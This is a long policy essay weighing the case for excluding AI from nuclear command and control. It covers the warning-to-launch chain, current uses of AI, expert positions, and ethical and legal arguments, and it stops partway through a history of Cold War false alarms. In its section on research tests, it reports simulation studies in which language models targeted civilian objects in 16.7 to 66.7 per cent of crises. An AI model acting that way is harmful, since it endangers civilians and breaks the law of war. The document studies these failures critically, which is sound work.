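# The case for excluding AI from all nuclear command and control, and the replies to it

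## Nuclear command and control and what excluding AI would mean

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces. It covers who may order what, and by which procedure. In the United States, only the president may order the use of a nuclear weapon. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system that carries information to the president and the president's order to the forces. It includes satellites, radars, computers, radio links, command posts and aircraft, and the people and procedures that connect them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means.

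The United States is modernising its nuclear command and control system, much of which dates from the Cold War, and its commanders want to use artificial intelligence (AI) in it. Hardly anyone in the debate wants a machine to give the launch order, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. Some officers, scientists, religious leaders and disarmament campaigners argue for keeping AI out of nuclear decision-making altogether. How much that would exclude depends on what the system does and what counts as AI.

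US doctrine divides nuclear command and control (NC2) into five functions. Force management covers assigning, training, maintaining and supplying the forces. Planning produces the war plans, and situation monitoring gathers information on forces, possible targets and events abroad. Decision-making is the review and consultation that precede an order, and force direction is carrying out the order, including an order to stop. A rule that only a human may launch applies to the last two functions, while a rule against AI anywhere in nuclear command applies to all five. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) puts the hardware behind these functions at more than 250 separate programmes, serving an arsenal of over 3,700 weapons.

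The whole design has to meet what specialists call the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use (positive control), and they must never detonate or launch without that order (negative control). Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 modernisation, describes the tolerance for error under this standard as effectively zero. The two demands conflict because a lock or a second signature that makes unauthorised use harder can also slow authorised use. A designer who adds speed therefore has to show that it doesn't make accidental or unauthorised use more likely.

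### Three kinds of software

People in this debate use "AI" for programs that work and fail in quite different ways.

Rule-based software follows if/then instructions written by programmers. The same input gives the same output every time, and after a failure engineers can trace the cause in the code. Mishra and Reiner write in their technical primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), that missile early-warning systems rely on such software to identify a launch and its trajectory before human operators validate the result. Nuclear planners have historically preferred rule-based software because they can predict and verify what it will do.

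A machine-learning classifier adjusts its internal numbers on a large set of examples until it sorts them correctly, then applies what it has learned to new cases, without anyone writing the rule. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives the example of software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Classifiers can beat hand-written rules at such tasks, but they tend to do worse when conditions differ from those in the training examples, and even their designers often cannot explain a particular output.

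A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on large amounts of text and generates new text in response to a request. It could summarise intelligence reports, draft a list of military options or write a case for one of them. It can also produce fluent but false statements, which engineers call hallucinations.

Sources disagree on whether the first kind counts as AI. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence defined AI as the ability of a computer system to do tasks that traditionally required human intelligence, which covers all three kinds. In the Federation of American Scientists publication, the summary of an expert workshop counts rule-based programs as "classic AI", while a background paper uses "AI", in the nuclear context, mostly for systems that learn from data. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is "already in" nuclear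 command comes from these differing definitions.

### From a warning to a launch

The US system is the best documented. The sequence below comes from Hays, who uses unclassified material to trace the system through a hypothetical Russian first strike. Some parts, such as the details of the warhead locks, remain secret.

**Detection.** Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars such as the one at Clear, Alaska, track objects in flight. The satellites will probably give the first indication. US practice requires confirmation from independent kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology, so that a fault in one kind is not mistaken for an attack. By the 1970s, Defense Support Program satellites were already using automatic recognition of infrared signatures to tell missile plumes from background clutter. Machine learning could make finer distinctions. Agahi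 lists three uses for it: discarding false missile tracks, comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and spotting unusual readings that suggest a sensor is broken.

**Assessment.** Officers then hold a series of conferences over secure lines to judge whether the signals amount to an attack. The early sessions assess the warning data. If the signs of an attack grow stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details of the launch and coordinates a response. AI can be used here for data fusion, which merges many sensor feeds into one picture, or, more ambitiously, to estimate what an adversary intends. Officers can tell from a sensor reading whether an object is a missile, but what the launch means depends on politics and the state of the crisis, and Agahi doubts that AI systems have that context.

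**Conference with the president.** The National Military Command Center at the Pentagon connects the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. Most of the options in it are ready-made, and STRATCOM's planners can adapt them to the crisis. Software used at this point is decision support, which means it gathers or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Hays suggests that AI could model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reactions and suggest options the advisers had missed. A language model could write the briefing.

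**The order.** If the president decides to strike, he proves his identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and selects an option. The participants in this debate want no AI in this step, except for advocates of a "dead hand", a system that would launch retaliation if the leadership were destroyed.

**Transmission.** The command center and STRATCOM turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it over several channels at once. These include satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which aircraft transmit through long trailing antennas to reach submerged submarines. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to choose the route. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick 2025) reports that Neuman told a conference that signals will travel in a hundred directions, that an adversary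 may have compromised some of the paths, and that no human operator could tell which was safest. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk because it could unintentionally cut a key decision-maker out of the exchange.

**Launch.** Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must act independently, and neither knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most US weapons also carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authenticated command. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can disable an intercontinental missile once it has left its silo. AI might help to verify codes or watch for anomalies. Hays warns that it could also erode friction that the locks' designers deliberately added to allow a last human check.

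How much the early steps matter depends on when a country plans to fire. Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The alternatives are to wait for the first detonations, or to ride out the whole attack and respond afterwards. US plans contain elements of all three, and the government is deliberately vague about its intentions. If a country rides out the attack, the explosions confirm that it was real. A president deciding whether to launch on warning has only the sensor data and the interpretations of it by officers and software, with at most about half an hour before impact. A classifier at the detection step therefore supplies part of the evidence on which the president acts, even though it has no role in giving the order. This is the main reason some critics are not satisfied with a ban on automated launch.

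### What is known about AI in the system in 2026

Nobody disputes that rule-based automation has been part of US missile warning for decades. Some machine learning is now used around the warning system too. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, has a tool called Pathfinder, which Mishra and Reiner say combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that NORAD previously kept in separate systems. The 30 specialists at a Federation of American Scientists workshop in Washington in February 2025 agreed that AI was already used in early warning and signal processing. They thought the military was probably exploring newer learning methods, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI for nuclear command.

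Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with the workshop's findings. Definitions explain part of the difference, since someone who does not count rule-based software as AI will find little AI in NC3. The rest may depend on where NC3 ends. Shanahan distinguishes the nuclear system itself from the many intelligence and conventional networks that feed it, and Pathfinder could belong to either. His claim about intentions looks too strong, though. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, had told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of adopting machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture.

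Even where AI is wanted, much of the American equipment is too old to run it. In January 2026 Hays wrote that the United States had "not made an explicit policy decision" to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear applications were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continued, including on the cybersecurity of NC3. The newest warning project on public record is still a plan. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in September 2026 that it would develop technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that human analysts might miss.

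Shanahan worries more about a less direct route, in which an analyst outside the nuclear system could use a language model to help write an assessment that then feeds into nuclear planning with no record of how it was produced. The president's advisers would not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. Such tools are spreading fast. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its staff, in December 2025, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of an article by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs*. In The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, the journalist Daniel Boguslaw argued in June 2026 that AI was entering through "left of launch" operations, which try to predict an enemy launch and disable the missiles before they fly. His claim is compatible with Scharre and Depp's if most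 of that work is done in intelligence and conventional strike units, outside NC3 in the strict sense.

The Pentagon's rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether any certified component contains a learned model. No public evidence confirms or rules out a language model inside the US system. The workshop participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI. Congress stated a general principle in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement of positive human action in carrying out a presidential order. Even less is publicly known about Russia and China.

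### How far people want to go

A public debate held on 24 January 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, showed the range of opinion. The motion in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), named after the centre's Project on Nuclear Issues, was that the United States should increase its reliance on AI to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems. Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence consultant who had worked at the Pentagon, spoke for it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a co-author of the 2026 assessment above, spoke against it. Mineiro admitted at the outset that she was probably exaggerating a little for the occasion, and both speakers moved towards the middle under questioning.

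Mineiro defended a launch-only ban, under which AI must not decide or execute a launch but may be used elsewhere. She found AI appropriate for "just about the entire NC3 system", except for automated weapons release without human supervision. Using the broad definition of AI in US law, she said engineers already used it throughout the system, from chip design to the processing of missile-warning data. But she thought AI becomes less effective and less appropriate as the process nears the choice of a counter-strike, and she did not want generative models to help devise the response.

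Serving officers have taken much the same position. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, promised in March 2025 that "there will always be a human making the decision", and that this human would be the president. Cotton had said of nuclear decisions in October 2024 that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". Trevithick, who quotes both men, also reports that Cotton wanted AI to help him answer a president's request for a plan with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, which a launch-only ban permits.

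Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who commanded a bomber squadron and a wing with a nuclear mission, opposes AI in the president's nuclear decisions but does not ask for its removal from the rest of nuclear command. He argued in Stars and Stripes that "America must reject AI in the decision-making process for presidential nuclear actions". His objection covers advice too, since one of the dangers he describes is a system that misreads satellite images and recommends a pre-emptive strike. He would instead fund improvements such as better "intelligence fusion", without specifying what software would do the fusing. But a misread image can mislead a president just as well when a human briefer presents it, so the danger he describes begins before the stage his ban covers.

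Scharre's objection reaches those earlier steps. He opposed AI in decisions about using nuclear weapons and "even information that feeds into the decision-making" where that information might look different in a crisis. Yet he called it sensible to design chips with AI, to fly aircraft on autopilot and to have computer vision pick out mobile missile launchers. He thought a simple automated check, such as a reminder to confirm that someone had done a task, could be helpful. The cases differ in whether engineers have plenty of data, a clear standard of success and conditions that peacetime testing can reproduce. Engineers have all three for landing an aircraft but not for predicting a surprise attack, because nobody has data on nuclear wars. Scharre called a system that makes such predictions "a terrible application". The kind of software also matters to him, because engineers can usually work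 out afterwards why a rule-based program failed but have no good way to find out why a large neural network gave a particular answer. He said at the CSIS debate that truly explainable AI would change matters completely but was a long way off.

According to the Dnes.bg summary, Dumbacher holds that people must keep control of nuclear early warning until engineers can prevent hallucinations and spoofing, which implies that the restriction could one day end.

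Total exclusion would bar AI from every part of nuclear command and control, including warning and advice. Maness, Scharre and Dumbacher do not hold this position, though campaigners for exclusion use many of the same arguments. Shanahan invokes the precautionary principle and accepts that close study might justify outright prohibitions in some places, but also expects AI to be valuable in warhead design and weapon safety. Under the broad legal definition of AI, total exclusion taken literally would require removing automatic signal processing that US missile warning has used for half a century. No human crew could do that work by hand in the time available. The demand is easier to meet if AI means only software that learns from data. It would then leave the old rule-based programs in place, keep classifiers and language models out of new ones, and require NORAD to give up or isolate tools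 such as Pathfinder.

The case for exclusion rests on three arguments. First, an algorithm cannot weigh the ethics of using nuclear weapons, because it neither understands nor bears the consequences. Second, automation replaces human judgement in a crisis, when it is most needed, because people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output over their own doubts. Third, faster machines leave leaders less time to think, because commanders and adversaries come to expect decisions at the machines' pace.

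## Whether an algorithm can weigh the ethics of a nuclear strike

People who say that an algorithm cannot weigh the ethics of a nuclear strike may mean any of three things. Some mean that moral judgement is not a kind of calculation, so no program could exercise it, however good its data. Others mean that a machine has no conscience and does not grasp what is at stake. Still others mean that nobody can hold a machine to account. Speakers often mix these claims. Maness, the retired Air Force colonel, moves from the machine's lack of empathy to the president's accountability within a few lines. The claims need separate treatment because a reply that refutes one may not refute the others.

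### Moral judgement and calculation

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, deals largely with AI. An encyclical is a papal letter that ranks among the highest forms of Catholic teaching. In paragraph 198, on weapons, Leo writes that AI can only make conflict quicker and more impersonal, turning defence into threat prediction and "reducing victims to data". He fears that people will come to see violence as something that "needs only to be optimized". He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems", and adds, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." Albert (2026), in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, treats the passage as the pope's hardest challenge to Catholics who work on military technology, as Albert does.

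Leo's objection concerns justification. A planner may calculate that one strike would kill fewer people than another without showing that either is permissible. But Leo has already ruled out nuclear strikes on other grounds. Love (2026) explains in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* that Leo upholds his predecessor's teaching that even possessing nuclear weapons is immoral, and that he calls it an error to believe that security depends on nuclear deterrence. Someone who holds that view does not need anybody to weigh a strike, and very simple software could follow a rule never to fire. The argument about calculation matters more to people who think firing might sometimes be right and need someone to judge when.

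To see where that judgement comes in, suppose sensors report an attack, officers put the chance that it is real at 70 per cent (an invented figure), and the president can fire now or wait.

| Option | Deaths if the attack is real | Deaths if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 40 million own citizens, 50 million in the adversary's country | 40 million own citizens, 50 million in the adversary's country |
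| Wait | 60 million own citizens, 20 million in the adversary's country | None |

If the attack is real, firing at once destroys some missiles that the adversary has held back, which saves 20 million of the president's own citizens. It also kills more people on the other side, because more of the president's missiles launch before the attack can destroy them. If the alarm is false, firing starts a nuclear war.

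An analyst finds the expected deaths for an option by multiplying the deaths in each case by the probability of that case and adding the results. Waiting leads to an average of 0.7 × 60 = 42 million deaths among the president's own citizens, while firing kills 40 million whether or not the attack is real.

| Whose deaths count | Fire now | Wait | Fewer expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own citizens only | 40 million | 42 million | Fire now |
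| Everyone equally | 90 million | 56 million | Wait |

The sensor data are the same in both rows, but the recommendation changes because the analyst has changed the value of a foreigner's life. Call that value *w*, where 0 means that deaths in the adversary's country do not count and 1 means that they count as much as deaths at home. The expected death toll, weighted by *w*, is 40 + 50*w* million for firing and *p*(60 + 20*w*) million for waiting, where *p* is the probability that the attack is real. If *p* is 70 per cent, waiting is better when *w* exceeds one eighteenth. If *w* exceeds two thirds, waiting is better even when the attack is certain.

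The calculation also needs a value for retaliation. Some people hold that a country must retaliate against a nuclear attack, as punishment or to keep its threats credible, and waiting is risky because the first strike may destroy its means of doing so. If an analyst counts all lives equally but treats the loss of retaliation against a real attack as an additional harm equal to 49 million deaths, the result is again "fire now." That figure cannot come from radar data. Whether a leader should carry out a deterrent threat once it has failed is a separate dispute.

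How much risk of error to accept is also a moral choice. To minimise expected deaths among its own citizens, the government in the example would fire whenever the probability that the attack was real exceeded two thirds. It would therefore accept a chance of almost one in three of starting a nuclear war because of a false alarm. A president might refuse to accept even a one in a thousand chance, even if launching would minimise expected deaths. Many people also think that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death. On that view, the deaths of 90 million people after a mistaken launch are worse than the same number of deaths from someone else's attack.

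Software can do this arithmetic and could usefully show a president how the answer changes with the values, but it cannot derive those values from the sensor data. Yet any program that ranks "fire" above "wait" has traded some deaths against others. An auditor could find that trade-off in the code of a rule-based program, but a language model would acquire it in training, and perhaps nobody could say what it was. If such a program does the weighing, the people who built and trained it have made the moral choice, long before the crisis and possibly without noticing.

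This supports a limited version of the claim about calculation. Every such calculation needs moral premises from outside, but a program could still work out what follows from premises people gave it.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that the greater danger is that leaders will stop questioning the premises. He examines a principle of just war theory, the tradition that sets moral conditions for going to war and for fighting, under which a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success. No dataset can determine which kind of success to aim for, though applying the principle looks like a natural task for statistical software. Success for Ukraine could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. He writes that software would have correctly predicted NATO's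 quick victory in Libya in 2011 without addressing what would become of the country afterwards. The table above has a similar fault because its two rows leave out a president's other options, such as telephoning the adversary's leader or ordering a single symbolic strike.

Renic's main historical example is Vietnam, where American officials relied on enemy body counts and misjudged the enemy's will to fight. They did so without any AI, so the example is evidence against trusting numbers too much, whoever produces them. AI makes the danger worse only if its numbers look more authoritative.

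### The legal tests

The law of war does not allow commanders simply to minimise total deaths. Under the principle of distinction they must direct attacks at military objectives and never at civilians as such. Under the principle of proportionality they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The 50 million deaths in the adversary's country therefore have a different legal character depending on whether the missiles were aimed at cities or at silos, which the table does not record. "Excessive" also has no exchange rate behind it. A lawyer has to compare civilian lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. (A separate rule of proportionality governs self-defence, and limits how much force a state may use in answer to an attack.)

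The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, applied these principles to nuclear weapons in an advisory opinion of July 1996. The judges found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said they could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. They split seven to seven on the paragraph containing both findings, and the president's casting vote carried it. Of the seven who voted against it, some wanted a complete prohibition and others thought the general finding went too far.

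The judges left open the kind of case that the president in the example faces, so a program could not look up the answer. It could check a list of targets against the rules on protected sites, or summarise the opinions on both sides. But to recommend a strike as lawful, it would have to take a side in an unsettled dispute, as a human lawyer would.

David Scheffer, the first US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that the encyclical closely echoes established principles of international law. Leo goes further than the judges did on nuclear weapons, because he allows no exception for the survival of a state.

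### Conscience and the grasp of what is at stake

In the CSIS debate, Scharre said that an AI system will "never feel sick to its stomach about the consequences of getting it wrong". He contrasted it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a report of incoming American missiles to be false, knowing that millions could die if he was mistaken. Maness writes in Stars and Stripes that AI lacks the empathy and sense of responsibility that keep leaders grounded, and he credits President Kennedy's restraint with averting nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Mineiro largely agreed with Scharre on the facts about machines, saying that AI is not emotional and does not understand context.

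The argument also assumes that people make better decisions when they feel the weight of them. Dread may make a person recheck the evidence, and conscience may lead an officer to refuse an order. But emotion can also lead to worse decisions. Renic lists revenge, fear, love and frustration among the causes of reckless wars, and he accepts that software free of them might help leaders recognise wars they should not fight, though he doubts that the benefit would outweigh the harm. A president who has just learned that missiles are approaching his capital may feel dread or rage. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, which could be explained equally well by leaders' conscience or by their fear of retaliation.

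Scharre and Maness also claim that a machine does not understand what it is dealing with. Erskine and Miller (2026) put this in technical terms in *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of research on AI and decisions to go to war. A language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next. In their view, it can appear to deliberate, use judgement and reflect on itself without doing any of these things. Their description of the mechanism is accurate, but it does not settle how well a model can handle a moral problem, which researchers have tested directly.

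In many of the tests, people judge moral advice. *Position* (2026), a review of research on moral reasoning in language models, cites evidence that people see the models as comparable to expert ethicists. The expert in several such comparisons is the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in a New York Times column. The pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* took twenty dilemmas from the column and asked people whether his advice or GPT-4's was more useful. The researchers first gave the model a sample of his writing so that style would not decide the comparison. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often could not tell whether a person or a model had written a moral justification, and their preference for the model's judgements was stronger in complex cases. But they agreed more with a justification when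 they believed a human had written it.

A machine can therefore produce a competent moral argument, but the studies are weaker evidence that it can be relied on to judge well. The review distinguishes between matching the values that people commonly hold, which most tests measure, and applying a moral principle correctly to a particular case, which few measure. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes researchers for often scoring a model's verdict and ignoring the reasoning that led to it. Test dilemmas are also usually short, with the morally relevant facts already picked out. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which compared six models with lay people and professional philosophers, added new scenarios to test whether respondents notice those facts for themselves. An adviser in a nuclear crisis would have to notice them in a mass of conflicting reports.

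Consistency is another problem. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the experimenter relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a president could not use a recommendation that depends on how the options are labelled.

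Tests on the law of war are closer to the military setting. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions written from American military sources, including the law of war and the rules of engagement. Performance varied widely, and the paper reports "systematic failures in alignment". Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three models, all since superseded, through 90 simulated conventional and political crises. Each model breached the principle of distinction by targeting civilian objects, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. None of these studies tests the moral advice models give on an uncertain warning of nuclear attack.

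Better test scores would not satisfy everyone who makes the argument from conscience. A model that can write an excellent case for waiting can also write one for firing if asked, and Scharre wants a decision-maker who would be moved by the case for waiting. People who value conscience because it prevents wars should in principle drop their objection if a machine proved safer. Maness, however, says that the president must bear the moral weight of using nuclear weapons, "accountable to God, the American people, and world history". He treats human conscience as a condition of having the right to decide, and a machine could not meet that condition by doing well on tests.

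### The human standard of comparison

Defenders of AI can fairly ask how well people weigh these matters. Renic calls the human record dismal. Throughout history, governments have overestimated their chances of victory in war and underestimated the losses. In February 2022, both Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

In nuclear war, the president does only part of the ethical weighing. For most of the options, planners have already chosen the targets and accepted an estimate of how many people would die, and the president picks from their list in a hurry. Planners can choose badly. The first integrated American nuclear war plan, which took effect in 1961, provided for strikes on both the Soviet Union and China, even if China had not joined the war. At a briefing in December 1960, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected to killing millions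 of Chinese in a war that might not be theirs. American practice has since changed, and guidance that the Pentagon published in 2013 requires nuclear plans to apply the principles of distinction and proportionality.

A fair test would therefore compare software with this process of prepared plans and hurried choice, not with an ideal statesman who has time to reflect. That weakens the argument from conscience, since much of the present system already runs on moral decisions that people wrote into procedures years earlier. But this doesn't show that software would do better. Shoup could see what the plan did and say why it was wrong. The weight a trained model gives to each moral consideration would be harder to see and so harder to object to, and a model trained on the record of past wars would learn from the judgements that Renic criticises.

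### Who answers for a mistake

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because they control it and can foresee its behaviour. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Its makers and operators then lack the control that would make it fair to blame them, and nobody else has it either.

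Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the system could choose unexpected targets, and the commander who sent the aircraft did not choose this one. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, and that using such a weapon would therefore be unethical.

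Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that society handles this problem with other technology by agreeing in advance on a tolerable failure rate. The designers answer for a system that fails more often than they promised, and a commander answers for using it outside the conditions it was built for. The remaining failures are accidents whose risk people knowingly accepted. This reply is reasonable for a delivery drone and perhaps for some conventional weapons, but not for a nuclear launch. The "always/never" standard allows practically no failures, so no one could treat a mistaken strike as an accident whose risk people had accepted.

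At the CSIS debate, Mineiro answered more simply that under a launch-only ban, a person always makes the decision and is accountable for it. "For nuclear employment, you always know who your command authority is, right?" she said. The moderator, Heather Williams, asked whether investigators could always trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had contributed to the president's picture of the situation and something went wrong. "No," Mineiro replied. "You would not."

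Her concession matters because when everyone involved has an excuse, it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Suppose a learned classifier mistakes a space launch for an attack, officers pass the assessment on, and the president orders a nuclear strike. The president acted on the best information he had, the officers followed procedure, and the engineers delivered software that had passed its tests. This problem could arise before AI, as in any large organisation, but learned software makes it worse because its errors are harder to trace than those of a rule-based program.

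Toni Erskine, a professor of international relations at the Australian National University, has led much of the research on AI in decisions to go to war. She and Miller place the gap in leaders' sense of responsibility. They argue that leaders remain fully responsible when they use AI, but may not feel responsible. Users may be tempted to treat a system that seems to reason, and even to deliberate about ethics, as an agent that can share the blame, which lets political and military leaders "off the moral hook". Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as "a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgment". Johnson, in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, adds that relying too much on machine advice and treating machines as human can both undermine people's moral agency.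 How far people defer to such advice is an empirical question, taken up later.

Mineiro's answer also assumes that a president who "answers for" a nuclear strike faces some consequence. But the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that presidents have at least presumptive immunity from criminal prosecution for their official acts, and after a large nuclear exchange there might be no functioning court or electorate. Accountability would help mainly before the order, by making the person who expects to answer for it think harder. If so, Erskine and Miller's worry is more serious than Matthias's puzzle about blame, since a president who believes the software shares the responsibility has less reason to question its output.

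Love reports that Leo sets three requirements for military AI in paragraph 200 of the encyclical. One is that people must be able to trace responsibility to human decisions and must not let it be "collapsed into 'the machine'". This asks for less than removing AI, and governments could partly meet it by recording which software contributed to each assessment and naming an officer who answers for it. The record would identify the responsible person, but it would not explain why the network made a mistake.

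### If a person still decides

A supporter of a launch-only ban can accept nearly all of this. If the president supplies the moral premises, feels the weight of the decision and answers for it, the argument so far does not obviously rule out using a program to track missiles. Leo forbids *entrusting* lethal decisions to machines and requires that force stay under human control, but he also writes that to disarm AI "does not mean rejecting technology". Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that on 30 October 2026 Leo repeated that decisions on the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". A government could keep a good deal of AI in its warning system and still meet that demand. Albert goes further and argues that democracies must be ready to use AI responsibly in war to protect the human dignity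 that Leo defends, but with much stronger guardrails than they have now.

The religious and scientific campaigners who met at the Vatican in July 2026 also did not call for total exclusion. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, "so that meaningful human control is maintained". The word "reckless" implies that some integration would be acceptable, but the declaration does not specify which. Erskine contributed to the deliberations on the text, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026).

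Still, a launch-only ban leaves some of the moral problem untouched. Ranking the president's options requires assigning values to lives and risks, so the objection about hidden premises applies to software that gives advice as much as to software that launches weapons. Even the designers of detection software must decide how strong a signal has to be before it raises an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more real attacks but also causes more false alarms. The president in the example faces the same question about acceptable error. However, engineers have had to set such thresholds since the first automated warning systems, so this is a reason for senior officials to choose them openly, not a reason to remove AI in particular. The difficulty of tracing errors does count against learned models anywhere in the chain that leads to a launch decision, including the early steps, but it counts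 much less against the old rule-based programs.

Negotiators have paid little attention to these early steps. Erskine and Miller point out that attempts to regulate military AI have dealt mainly with battlefield weapons, because software that advises a government on whether to go to war does not seem part of the process of killing. Nuclear policy is a partial exception. In recent planning guidance, the US Department of Defense promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, which on paper covers the information the president receives as well as the launch. But an officer who passes on a machine's assessment without being able to check it would still count as a human in the loop.

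## What human judgement contributed during past false alarms

People who want human judgement kept in nuclear command usually point to the Cold War, when officers several times decided that a computer's report of incoming missiles was wrong. *AI In The Line Of Fire* lists the American alarm of 1979 and the Soviet alarm of 1983 as close calls. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, credits a "human margin" with keeping 1983 "from becoming the last year of recorded history". How well these cases support the argument depends on what else the officers knew and on what would have happened if they had believed the computer.

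### Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. It had detected the Moon rising over Norway. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. The Moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds, and the designers had not programmed the computer to reject echoes that late, so it treated them as coming from something much closer.

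In the usual telling, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a surprise attack on the United States unlikely. The political scientist Nathan Orlando, quoted by the Russian-language outlet RTVI, credits the radar station, which traced the signals to the Moon before NORAD had informed the president. Both versions may be true, but the details rest largely on press reports and later retellings.

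### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

By 1979 the United States also had infrared satellites and a fixed series of conferences for judging sensor data. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the system, counted how often officers used each level. In the eighteen months to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. They escalated only four times to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, which includes the president.

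One of the four followed an alarm on 9 November 1979, when warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records. The missiles were simulated. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that test data had entered the live warning system. The exact cause is less certain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* attributes the failure to a technician who put a training tape in a computer, but adds that the Pentagon's investigator could not reproduce it. According to a Department of Defense memorandum to the president, the system was designed to send such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within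 minutes, though fighters had already taken off.

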